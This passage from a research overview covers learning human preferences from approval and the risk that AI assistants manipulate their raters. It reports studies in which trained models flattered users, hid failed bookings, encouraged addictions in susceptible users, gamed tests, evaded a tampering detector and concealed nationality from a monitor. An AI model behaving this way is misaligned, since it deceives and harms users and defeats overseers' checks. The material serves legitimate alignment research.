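Armstrong then suggested a familiarity score, which measures how close a situation is to those that people understand quickly and fully. The AI trusts people's answers where familiarity is high. Where it is medium, people sometimes correct their first answers after careful reflection, and the AI studies those corrections. Where it is low, the AI assumes that some answers are wrong in ways that no amount of reflection would reveal, and it identifies them by extending the pattern of corrections from the medium cases. Armstrong argued that the AI could not end up merely learning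 approval, because it starts from the assumption that approval is sometimes false.

The critic's main objection was that the AI would need a good prior over correct judgements, meaning sensible beliefs about the right answers before it sees any data. Suppose Hugh rates current accounts (familiarity 1.0) correctly, but overrates fixed-term accounts (familiarity 0.8) by 0.1 and bonds (familiarity 0.6) by 0.2. He now gives a rating of 0.7 to an exotic investment (familiarity 0.1). If his error keeps growing linearly as familiarity falls, he has overrated the investment by 0.45, and its correct rating is 0.25. If his error levels off at 0.2, because he only ever overlooks the withdrawal penalty, the correct rating is 0.5. Both patterns fit every correction he has made, but the investment is better than a savings account worth 0.4 only under the second.

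The critic also doubted that "correct" has a clear meaning in such cases, since nobody can put a person in a box to think for 500 years and see what they conclude. Armstrong replied that people know some typical features of failures, such as seductively presented answers, and that an AI should be able to use this knowledge.

The critic suggested another source of examples. If people can find the flaws in a rating system about as well as the AI can, they could collect plans that wrongly get a 1 and use them in training as known errors, much as security teams attack their own systems. The critic admitted that this did not quite work as stated. It would also fail against an AI better at finding flaws than people are.

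The familiarity score relies on people's errors in unfamiliar situations being similar to the errors they catch in half-familiar ones. Deliberate manipulation makes this less likely. If Arthur's argument still convinces Hugh after an afternoon's thought, Hugh never corrects his answer, so the training data don't record the error. Arthur might also make an exotic investment look like an ordinary savings account. A score based on appearances would then be high, leading Arthur to trust Hugh when Hugh is most confused.

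### Behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the need for a prior extends beyond a single proposal. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. The behaviour is π = p(R), and the assistant has to infer R from π. They make this task easier by assuming that the assistant already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. More ratings from Hugh would therefore add nothing, because they are part of the behaviour the assistant already knows.

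Any reward function R can fit π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. Unless the assistant assumes something about the planner, whatever it does will have a loss of at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The proof that this does not help has three steps:

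1. Every explanation (p, R) contains the behaviour, because running p on R gives π. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for π into an absurd explanation. For example, Hugh wants nothing and acts by reflex. Or he wants exactly what he does at every moment, whatever it is. Or he wants the opposite of everything he does and always picks the worst option.
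3. These absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.

Reversing both the goal and the competence in a sensible explanation also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. If Hugh wants to save money and is fairly good at it, his behaviour also fits a Hugh who wants to waste money and is equally bad at it. The programs describing these two Hughs are nearly the same length, so Arthur can't use simplicity to work out which one he is serving.

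The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The proof assumes a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, citing evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People who faced a well-known puzzle about gambles disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation of Hugh must therefore include facts about whose idea of rationality it uses, which his behaviour does not contain.

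Other measures of simplicity do not fix the method. The absurd explanations remain competitive when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three examples in the list, but it does not rule out mixtures of them.

People still manage to judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and no one can learn them from observation alone.

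One such assumption is that the way someone reaches a decision reveals what they want. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, though he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think he will win, based on his confidence. She would call in either case, but an observer who could read her reasoning would know which she wanted. To do that, the observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent Bob's cards and which represent his manner.

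### When the assistant causes the behaviour

An assistant that can change people makes the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an action overrides a person's preferences if it leads them to behave in ways that score far below the best possible by their own reward function. Identifying an override therefore requires knowing the reward function. The definition also has no natural starting point, so failing to turn Hugh into a perfectly rational person counts as overriding him too, if his mistakes lower his score enough. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the definition does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

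Even an assistant that knows what Hugh wants can gain by overriding him. Suppose the best possible year is worth 10 points to Hugh, and his own choices get him 7. An assistant that took over his behaviour and made it perfectly rational would get him the other 3. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of other researchers' argument that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational person.

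A small doubt about what an override means can also give Arthur an incentive to use it, even if Hugh is perfectly rational. Suppose Arthur could make Hugh love counting coins, with little effect on the rest of his life. By Hugh's present wants, the year would be worth 9.9 instead of 10. Arthur is 99% sure that those wants would still be the right standard, but sees a 1% chance that the new Hugh's wants would be, which would make the year worth 100. The override's expected value is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.8, which is more than 10, so Arthur goes ahead. Making the wrong interpretation unlikely isn't enough to prevent this, because the assistant chooses the override and will look for one with enormous value under that interpretation.

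### Allowing for what raters know

Since some assumption is unavoidable, researchers have asked what particular assumptions achieve. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* makes the modest assumption that developers can estimate how well each rater's answers are likely to match the rater's true preferences. The paper adjusts the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of learning from comparisons. For any two answers, the unadjusted model gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model with *β* set to 1.

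A simple adjustment is to multiply the difference in values by a reliability *k* between 0 and 1. Suppose raters prefer an accurate answer to a fluent but false one 60% of the time. In the ordinary model, *k* is 1, and the 60% implies that the accurate answer is better by 0.41. If the raters know little about the subject and *k* is 0.2, the same 60% implies a difference of 2.03, because even a large difference in quality would sway such raters only slightly. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the paper's adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than those produced by existing methods.

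Using a reliability *k* between 0 and 1 assumes that raters lean towards the truth at least slightly. If they prefer the fluent answer 60% of the time, the unadjusted model overvalues it by 0.41, and setting *k* to 0.2 raises the error to 2.03. To correct this systematic error, developers would need to know that these raters lean the wrong way on this kind of question.

Manipulation tends to create this case. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on approval made people accept more wrong answers, which also suggests that a rater's reliability can fall as the model gets better at pleasing them. Developers who measured *k* before training would then trust the answers too much afterwards.

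### Modelling what the rater believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose working out what a rater thought they were rating. If people approve of a robot hand because they wrongly believe it has grasped a ball, the system should treat their approval as approval of grasping the ball, not of what the hand actually did.

They describe each outcome by its features, such as the interest an account pays and whether it has a penalty. A person gives each feature a fixed weight. The true value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, and the person's rating is the weighted sum of the features they believe it has. Suppose Hugh gives 0.8 to an account with no penalty and 0.3 to an otherwise identical account with a penalty he has noticed. The penalty's weight is then −0.5. If he gives 0.9 to a bond whose penalty he has missed,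 and Arthur knows he missed it, Arthur can correct the rating to 0.4.

This handles a systematic error without asking Hugh to stop making it. Lang and Forré prove when it works. Let the linear map 𝓔 turn a set of weights into the ratings a person would give, and let Λ turn the same weights into true values. Let 𝓥 be the set of weights that prior knowledge allows. The ambiguity that remains after all the ratings are in is

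Λ(ker 𝓔 ∩ 𝓥).

Here ker 𝓔 contains every change to the weights that leaves all the ratings the same. The ambiguity disappears if no such change affects the true value of any possible outcome. One way to guarantee this is to show the person enough examples that the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features they believed they saw in the examples.

In one illustration, a person rates four pieces of code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability that the person doesn't notice. Since they never think they are looking at a vulnerability, their ratings would be the same whether they hated or loved vulnerabilities, and a system that learned from those ratings could end up rewarding vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth piece, with a vulnerability they do notice, removes the ambiguity, even though they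 still misjudge the earlier one.

Prior knowledge can sometimes replace an example. In another illustration, we want to learn how much a child likes rule-breaking, unusual storytelling, scariness and moral lessons in stories. Ratings of four well-chosen stories are enough to calculate the weight the child gives each of these features. If we already know that children's weight on scariness is the exact opposite of their weight on moral lessons, three are enough.

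The method depends on somebody knowing what the person believes, which is how it avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result. If Hugh saw every penalty and every benefit as its opposite, reversing all his weights would produce the same ratings. Only knowledge of his beliefs rules out this interpretation of the ratings.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model also works if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the exact model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. But a broader model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one. They suggest building it from the internal features of large AI models, because other research has found that linear maps can translate these features into concepts people understand. Their work is theoretical, and they leave testing this suggestion to others.

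The method can still work when Hugh is deceived about facts, provided the belief model includes the effect of the deception. If Arthur left the penalty out of his summary and the model records that Hugh didn't know about it, Hugh's overly high rating does no harm. The method doesn't correct for a change in Hugh's values, because it assumes that his weights are fixed. If months of alarming inflation charts have changed what Hugh wants, the method recovers the weights Arthur gave him. The method also depends on which examples Hugh sees, so an assistant that chose them could leave out the one case in which he would notice a penalty.

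### Keeping away from states in which the adviser is unreliable

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, takes another approach, in which the assistant avoids corrupting the overseer rather than decoding a corrupted overseer's answers. The assistant can delegate, which means handing a decision to a human adviser and learning from what the adviser does.

Kosoy calls a state corrupt if the reward the assistant receives there no longer matches the intended one. The adviser may also have become unreliable in such a state. For example, a state is corrupt if Hugh has been brainwashed and gives everything full marks. The assistant can't safely learn which states are corrupt by observing them, because the ratings there look excellent. Kosoy therefore changes each of the assistant's hypotheses about the world so that any corrupt state becomes a trap that gives no reward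 and that the assistant can never leave.

Suppose the inflation charts would raise this month's rating from 0.6 to 0.8, but Arthur thinks there is a 5% chance that they would corrupt Hugh. If Arthur expects to serve Hugh for 100 months at 0.6 a month, he would lose 60 by corrupting him. The expected loss from sending the charts is about 0.05 × 60 = 3, far more than the 0.2 Arthur could gain this month. When his hypotheses disagree about such a danger, Arthur lets Hugh decide and watches what he does. If Hugh sends himself a plain list of the bills instead, Arthur learns that the list is safe.

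That inference holds only if Hugh's own choices, while he is uncorrupted, do not lead to corruption. In the simplest version of the theory, the adviser may behave in any way once corrupted, as long as corrupting him requires an action he would never take himself. Kosoy has also extended the theory to cover partial corruption.

A critic worried that the assistant would need the right hypotheses from the start, including one that recognised the danger. Kosoy replied that a capable assistant needs a rich set of hypotheses anyway, and that it must already model people in detail to be dangerous. The critic suspected there are many more ways to be capable than to be both capable and safe. The critic also imagined an adviser who failed to realise that a complicated gadget was a self-replicating robot. Kosoy expected an adviser not to build anything they didn't understand, so the assistant would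 not build the gadget either.

That would limit the assistant to what a person can follow, much as Christiano's design does. To loosen the limit, Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning and act on a complicated plan only after writing out the case for it. The assistant would have to write its own explanations in the diary, using only arguments that the adviser could have produced. Kosoy acknowledged that this is not enough to prevent manipulation, because the assistant could write every argument for a plan and none against it. Kosoy hoped that some form of debate would help.

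When the critic asked what delegation adds to having a person review every action, Kosoy said that the current version is more or less an efficient way of doing that, with a cautious reviewer. The eventual aim is an assistant that does what the adviser would do at their best.

Kosoy's assumption deals with deliberate manipulation more directly than the others, because it gives Arthur a reason to leave Hugh's values alone even if Hugh would be delighted after being manipulated. But Hugh may not satisfy the assumption. People click on alarming charts without being prompted, join groups that change their views, and stay up late reading things that leave them angrier and less careful. If Hugh would open the charts on his own, Arthur learns by watching him that opening them is safe. And if a salesman wins Hugh over before Arthur is switched on, Hugh is corrupt from the start, and Arthur still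 learns from him what is safe.

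## What happens when models are trained on approval in practice?

When developers train language models on users' approval, the models can learn to lie to those users and encourage their addictions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. Evidence from real users is less direct, but companies that trained chatbots on hearts and thumbs-ups also got models that pleased people but did worse on other goals. Two training methods meant to prevent such problems have worked well in experiments, though software rather than people supplied the approval.

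### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already behaved safely in almost every case. In most of the experiments, another copy of the model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, but every rating came from a user who had already read the reply, so the model had the incentives of an ordinary reward maximiser.

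| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as drug use or theft | Encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure, claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | Play down the risks, so that more users try it |
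| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to manage the stock so that nobody would notice.

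The model influences users differently in each setting. A false booking confirmation changes what the user believes. In the advice setting, the model also changes what the user does, because users who take the harmful step enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The therapy users already wanted support for their habit, so the model only had to learn what they would reward. Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values, which their experiments did not measure.

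### How the model found susceptible users

In these first experiments, every user was susceptible, meaning they would reward a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for the therapy setting, because many people would appreciate hearing a difficult truth. They added independent-minded users and gave the model notes on each user's character, similar to those a commercial chatbot's memory feature provides. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else suitable advice.

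A model can gain approval by exploiting a weakness that few users have, because it can treat those users differently. Suppose most users rate honest advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while susceptible users rate honest advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone honest advice gets an average rating of 0.790, and encouraging everyone gets 0.116. Encouraging only the susceptible users gets the highest average, 0.802, and the other 98% never see anything wrong.

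The model could find susceptible users even when the notes did not describe them as gullible. In one follow-up experiment, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another, the opening messages gave no clue, so the model had to work out which users were susceptible during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

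We would expect this incentive to produce those mistakes. With the ratings in the example, encouragement has the higher expected rating when the model estimates a more than 54% chance that the user is susceptible. Some independent users will then get harmful replies because they resemble susceptible ones.

Arthur talks to Hugh every day, so he would have much better clues than a favourite colour. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply. The model can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to one person.

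### What standard tests missed

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that include the user's own guess, which may be wrong. In the other, it comments on a poem, argument or maths solution that the user claims to like or dislike.

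Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained only on susceptible users. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model, probably because the tests lack the personal cues that trigger its harmful replies.

Adding ordinary safety training made the model look safer than it was. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

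The model's written reasoning revealed more but was hard to interpret. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to explain its motives before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It reasoned that a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days needed the drug to keep his job. When the notes instead described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model planned to warn him about relapsing. Williams and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model produces its replies.

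### Why a veto sometimes backfired

An outside reader can often tell when a user has rewarded a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues therefore had the language model GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

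In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which a user would probably discover eventually.

Suppose users rate a false confirmation 0.9, a doubt about the trip 0.6 and an honest report of the error 0.2. Without a veto, training favours the false confirmation. If the veto catches every false confirmation but misses the doubts, training favours the doubts. The honest report still comes last, because the veto doesn't change how users rate bad news.

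The veto model let much of the steering through, even though its input included the failed booking, which the user could not see, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

### The limits of simulated users

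These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they can't show how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to keep failing or for users' harmful choices to turn out well. They argue that their results still matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback that rewards harm. This follows only if the tactics that worked on simulated users would also work on that minority.

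The models were small by today's standards. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, because training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the models noticeably more harmful. The results therefore provide little evidence about slow influence, such as showing someone alarming inflation charts for months.

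Williams and colleagues did not repeat the study with real people because it would have been very expensive and might have been unethical. They draw some support from an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training a model on approval led real people to accept more wrong answers.

### Approval from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that real users leave on about 0.1% of its messages. Meta first trained a predictor on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. It then trained a larger model to write replies that scored higher on this estimate and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety.

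Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average estimate closely tracked the rate at which users actually left hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which handled at least a million prompts. A version trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than a version trained with no weight on them, and a version with three times the small weight received 28% more. If the starting rate was near the usual 0.1%, the 28% increase was from about 10 hearts to about 13 per 10,000 messages. Both versions trained on hearts scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and the one with the larger weight lost more helpfulness.

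The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model repeatedly ended replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a farewell can attract a heart without improving the answer. The predictor also tended to penalize appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward them. These results don't show that the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or values, and some users may simply have preferred the warmer tone.

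A more public failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began a full withdrawal three days later.

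OpenAI's tests missed the problem much as the tests in the simulated study did. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It released the model largely because users had responded well, so approval influenced both the training and the decision to launch.

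The update changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse.

Earlier the same week, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should make empty flattery less rewarding. But a system that maximises long-term satisfaction can also gain by changing what satisfies people, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

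*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user ratings of real conversations in which an AI might distort what users believe, value or do. Ratings were more often a thumbs-up in these conversations than in conversations overall, for every type of distortion studied. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings, but they warn that doing so could reward this kind of influence.

Akbulut and colleagues measured a chatbot's effects on real people, including on decisions with real stakes. But they had instructed the chatbot to influence participants, so the results don't show whether training on approval would teach a chatbot to influence people.

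### Rating one action while taking another

In the main tests of defences, the experiments on decoupled approval and MONA, programs or AI models provided the approval instead of people. Depending on the experiment, the agent could corrupt a stored number, a set of software tests, a written summary or the view of a camera. These experiments can show whether a training method stops rewarding corruption of a signal, but they do not measure effects on a person's beliefs or values.

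Decoupled approval, from Uesato and colleagues, was by their account the first such defence that anyone had tested on deep neural networks. As described earlier, the agent takes one action, *a*, and asks for a rating of another, *k*, which it draws independently. In the simpler of their two algorithms, it then updates its parameters *θ* by the rule

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · *d* · ∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*).

Here *α* is the step size, *d* is the rating the agent receives, and *π*(*k* | *s*) is the probability that it chooses *k* in situation *s*. The last term is the direction to move *θ* to make *k* more likely. An ordinary approval learner follows the same rule but always requests a rating for the action it has just taken, so *k* = *a*.

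The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every answer. In these symbols, *d* = *δ*(*s*, *k*) + *c*, where *δ*(*s*, *k*) is the supervisor's honest rating and *c* is the corruption, which may depend on how action *a* changed the world but not on *k*.

Suppose Arthur can send Hugh either a plain reminder about a bill, which deserves 0.5, or a flattering message, which deserves 0.2. Flattery puts Hugh in a good mood that adds 0.5 to his ratings. A single number *θ* sets the probability *p* that Arthur flatters him. A question about flattery raises *θ* by *α* × rating × (1 − *p*), and a question about the reminder lowers it by *α* × rating × *p*. On average, *θ* therefore changes by *α* × *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the average ratings of flattery and the reminder. With *α* set to 1, the average changes are:

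| Learner and effect of flattery | Arthur flatters 50% of the time | Arthur flatters 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | +0.050 | +0.032 |
| Decoupled, and flattery raises every rating | −0.075 | −0.048 |
| Decoupled, but flattery raises only the ratings of flattery | −0.013 | +0.016 |

When Hugh's good mood raises every rating equally, decoupling makes flattery rarer from either starting point. If his mood raises only his ratings of flattery, that assumption fails, and training makes flattery rarer if Arthur uses it less than 60% of the time but more common if he uses it more. Adding decoupling to a chatbot that already flatters most users could therefore make it flatter them more.

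Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not strictly hold even in their simulated world, where agents could change a stored rating by moving two blocks. The proof therefore doesn't cover the experiment, but decoupled agents still tampered less than agents that asked about their own actions.

Penalizing tampering directly failed. The researchers trained a detector on labelled examples, and it caught all the tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then penalized an ordinary agent whenever the detector flagged tampering. The agent eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Overall, it tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for the same kind of agent without the penalty. Unlike decoupling, the penalty depends on detecting tampering. As with the booking veto, the agent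 was still rewarded for whatever the detector missed.

Using human ratings would be much harder. Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, so a person who needed one second per rating would have to work nonstop for more than three years. With decoupling, people would also have to judge actions whose results they never see. Uesato and colleagues assume the supervisor can do this accurately, and leave open how to achieve it.

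### Approving a step before seeing its results

MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues described earlier, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximises *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each. In the first, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, which was scored on whether it passed them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that a useless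 program could pass. With MONA, it got lower scores during training but wrote better programs, as judged by tests it had not written.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the new text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues used synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. A Welsh applicant got a neutral description, while an otherwise identical English applicant got one full of doubts about their finances.

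The monitor hardly ever objected to either version of the model. The researchers tested whether nationality influenced the decisions by changing only the nationality in the application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

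Multi-step schemes returned in the loan test when the researchers based approval on an outcome, the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to sway the copy. This is the closest these experiments come to manipulating a judge, although the judge was a fixed language model.

The programming environment also allowed a single-step hack, the kind that MONA can't stop. The model could write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

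Like Christiano's design, MONA limits performance to what the overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, that top players found baffling during the game but later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such moves. For this reason, the researchers recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still usually detect and correct. They developed it for more capable systems whose plans people cannot reliably check.

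### When the approval is learned

The Camera Dropbox experiments mostly used ideal approval, calculated from a known solution to the task, which real overseers don't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens when a program has to learn from examples what to approve.

| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
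| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm what the original data show but don't come from new training. The last row comes from Heath's own small experiment. One simple statistical model estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack. The agent's approval was the difference between the two estimates.

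The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and it usually failed at the task. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little opportunity to sneak in two. Heath says longer training might make the agent more useful or bring the hacking back. Most settings also had only one run, so chance could have affected the results.

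The learned approver's task was also easier than Hugh's would be, because nothing the agent did could change how the approver scored the next move. Anything Arthur tells Hugh may affect how Hugh judges the next proposal.
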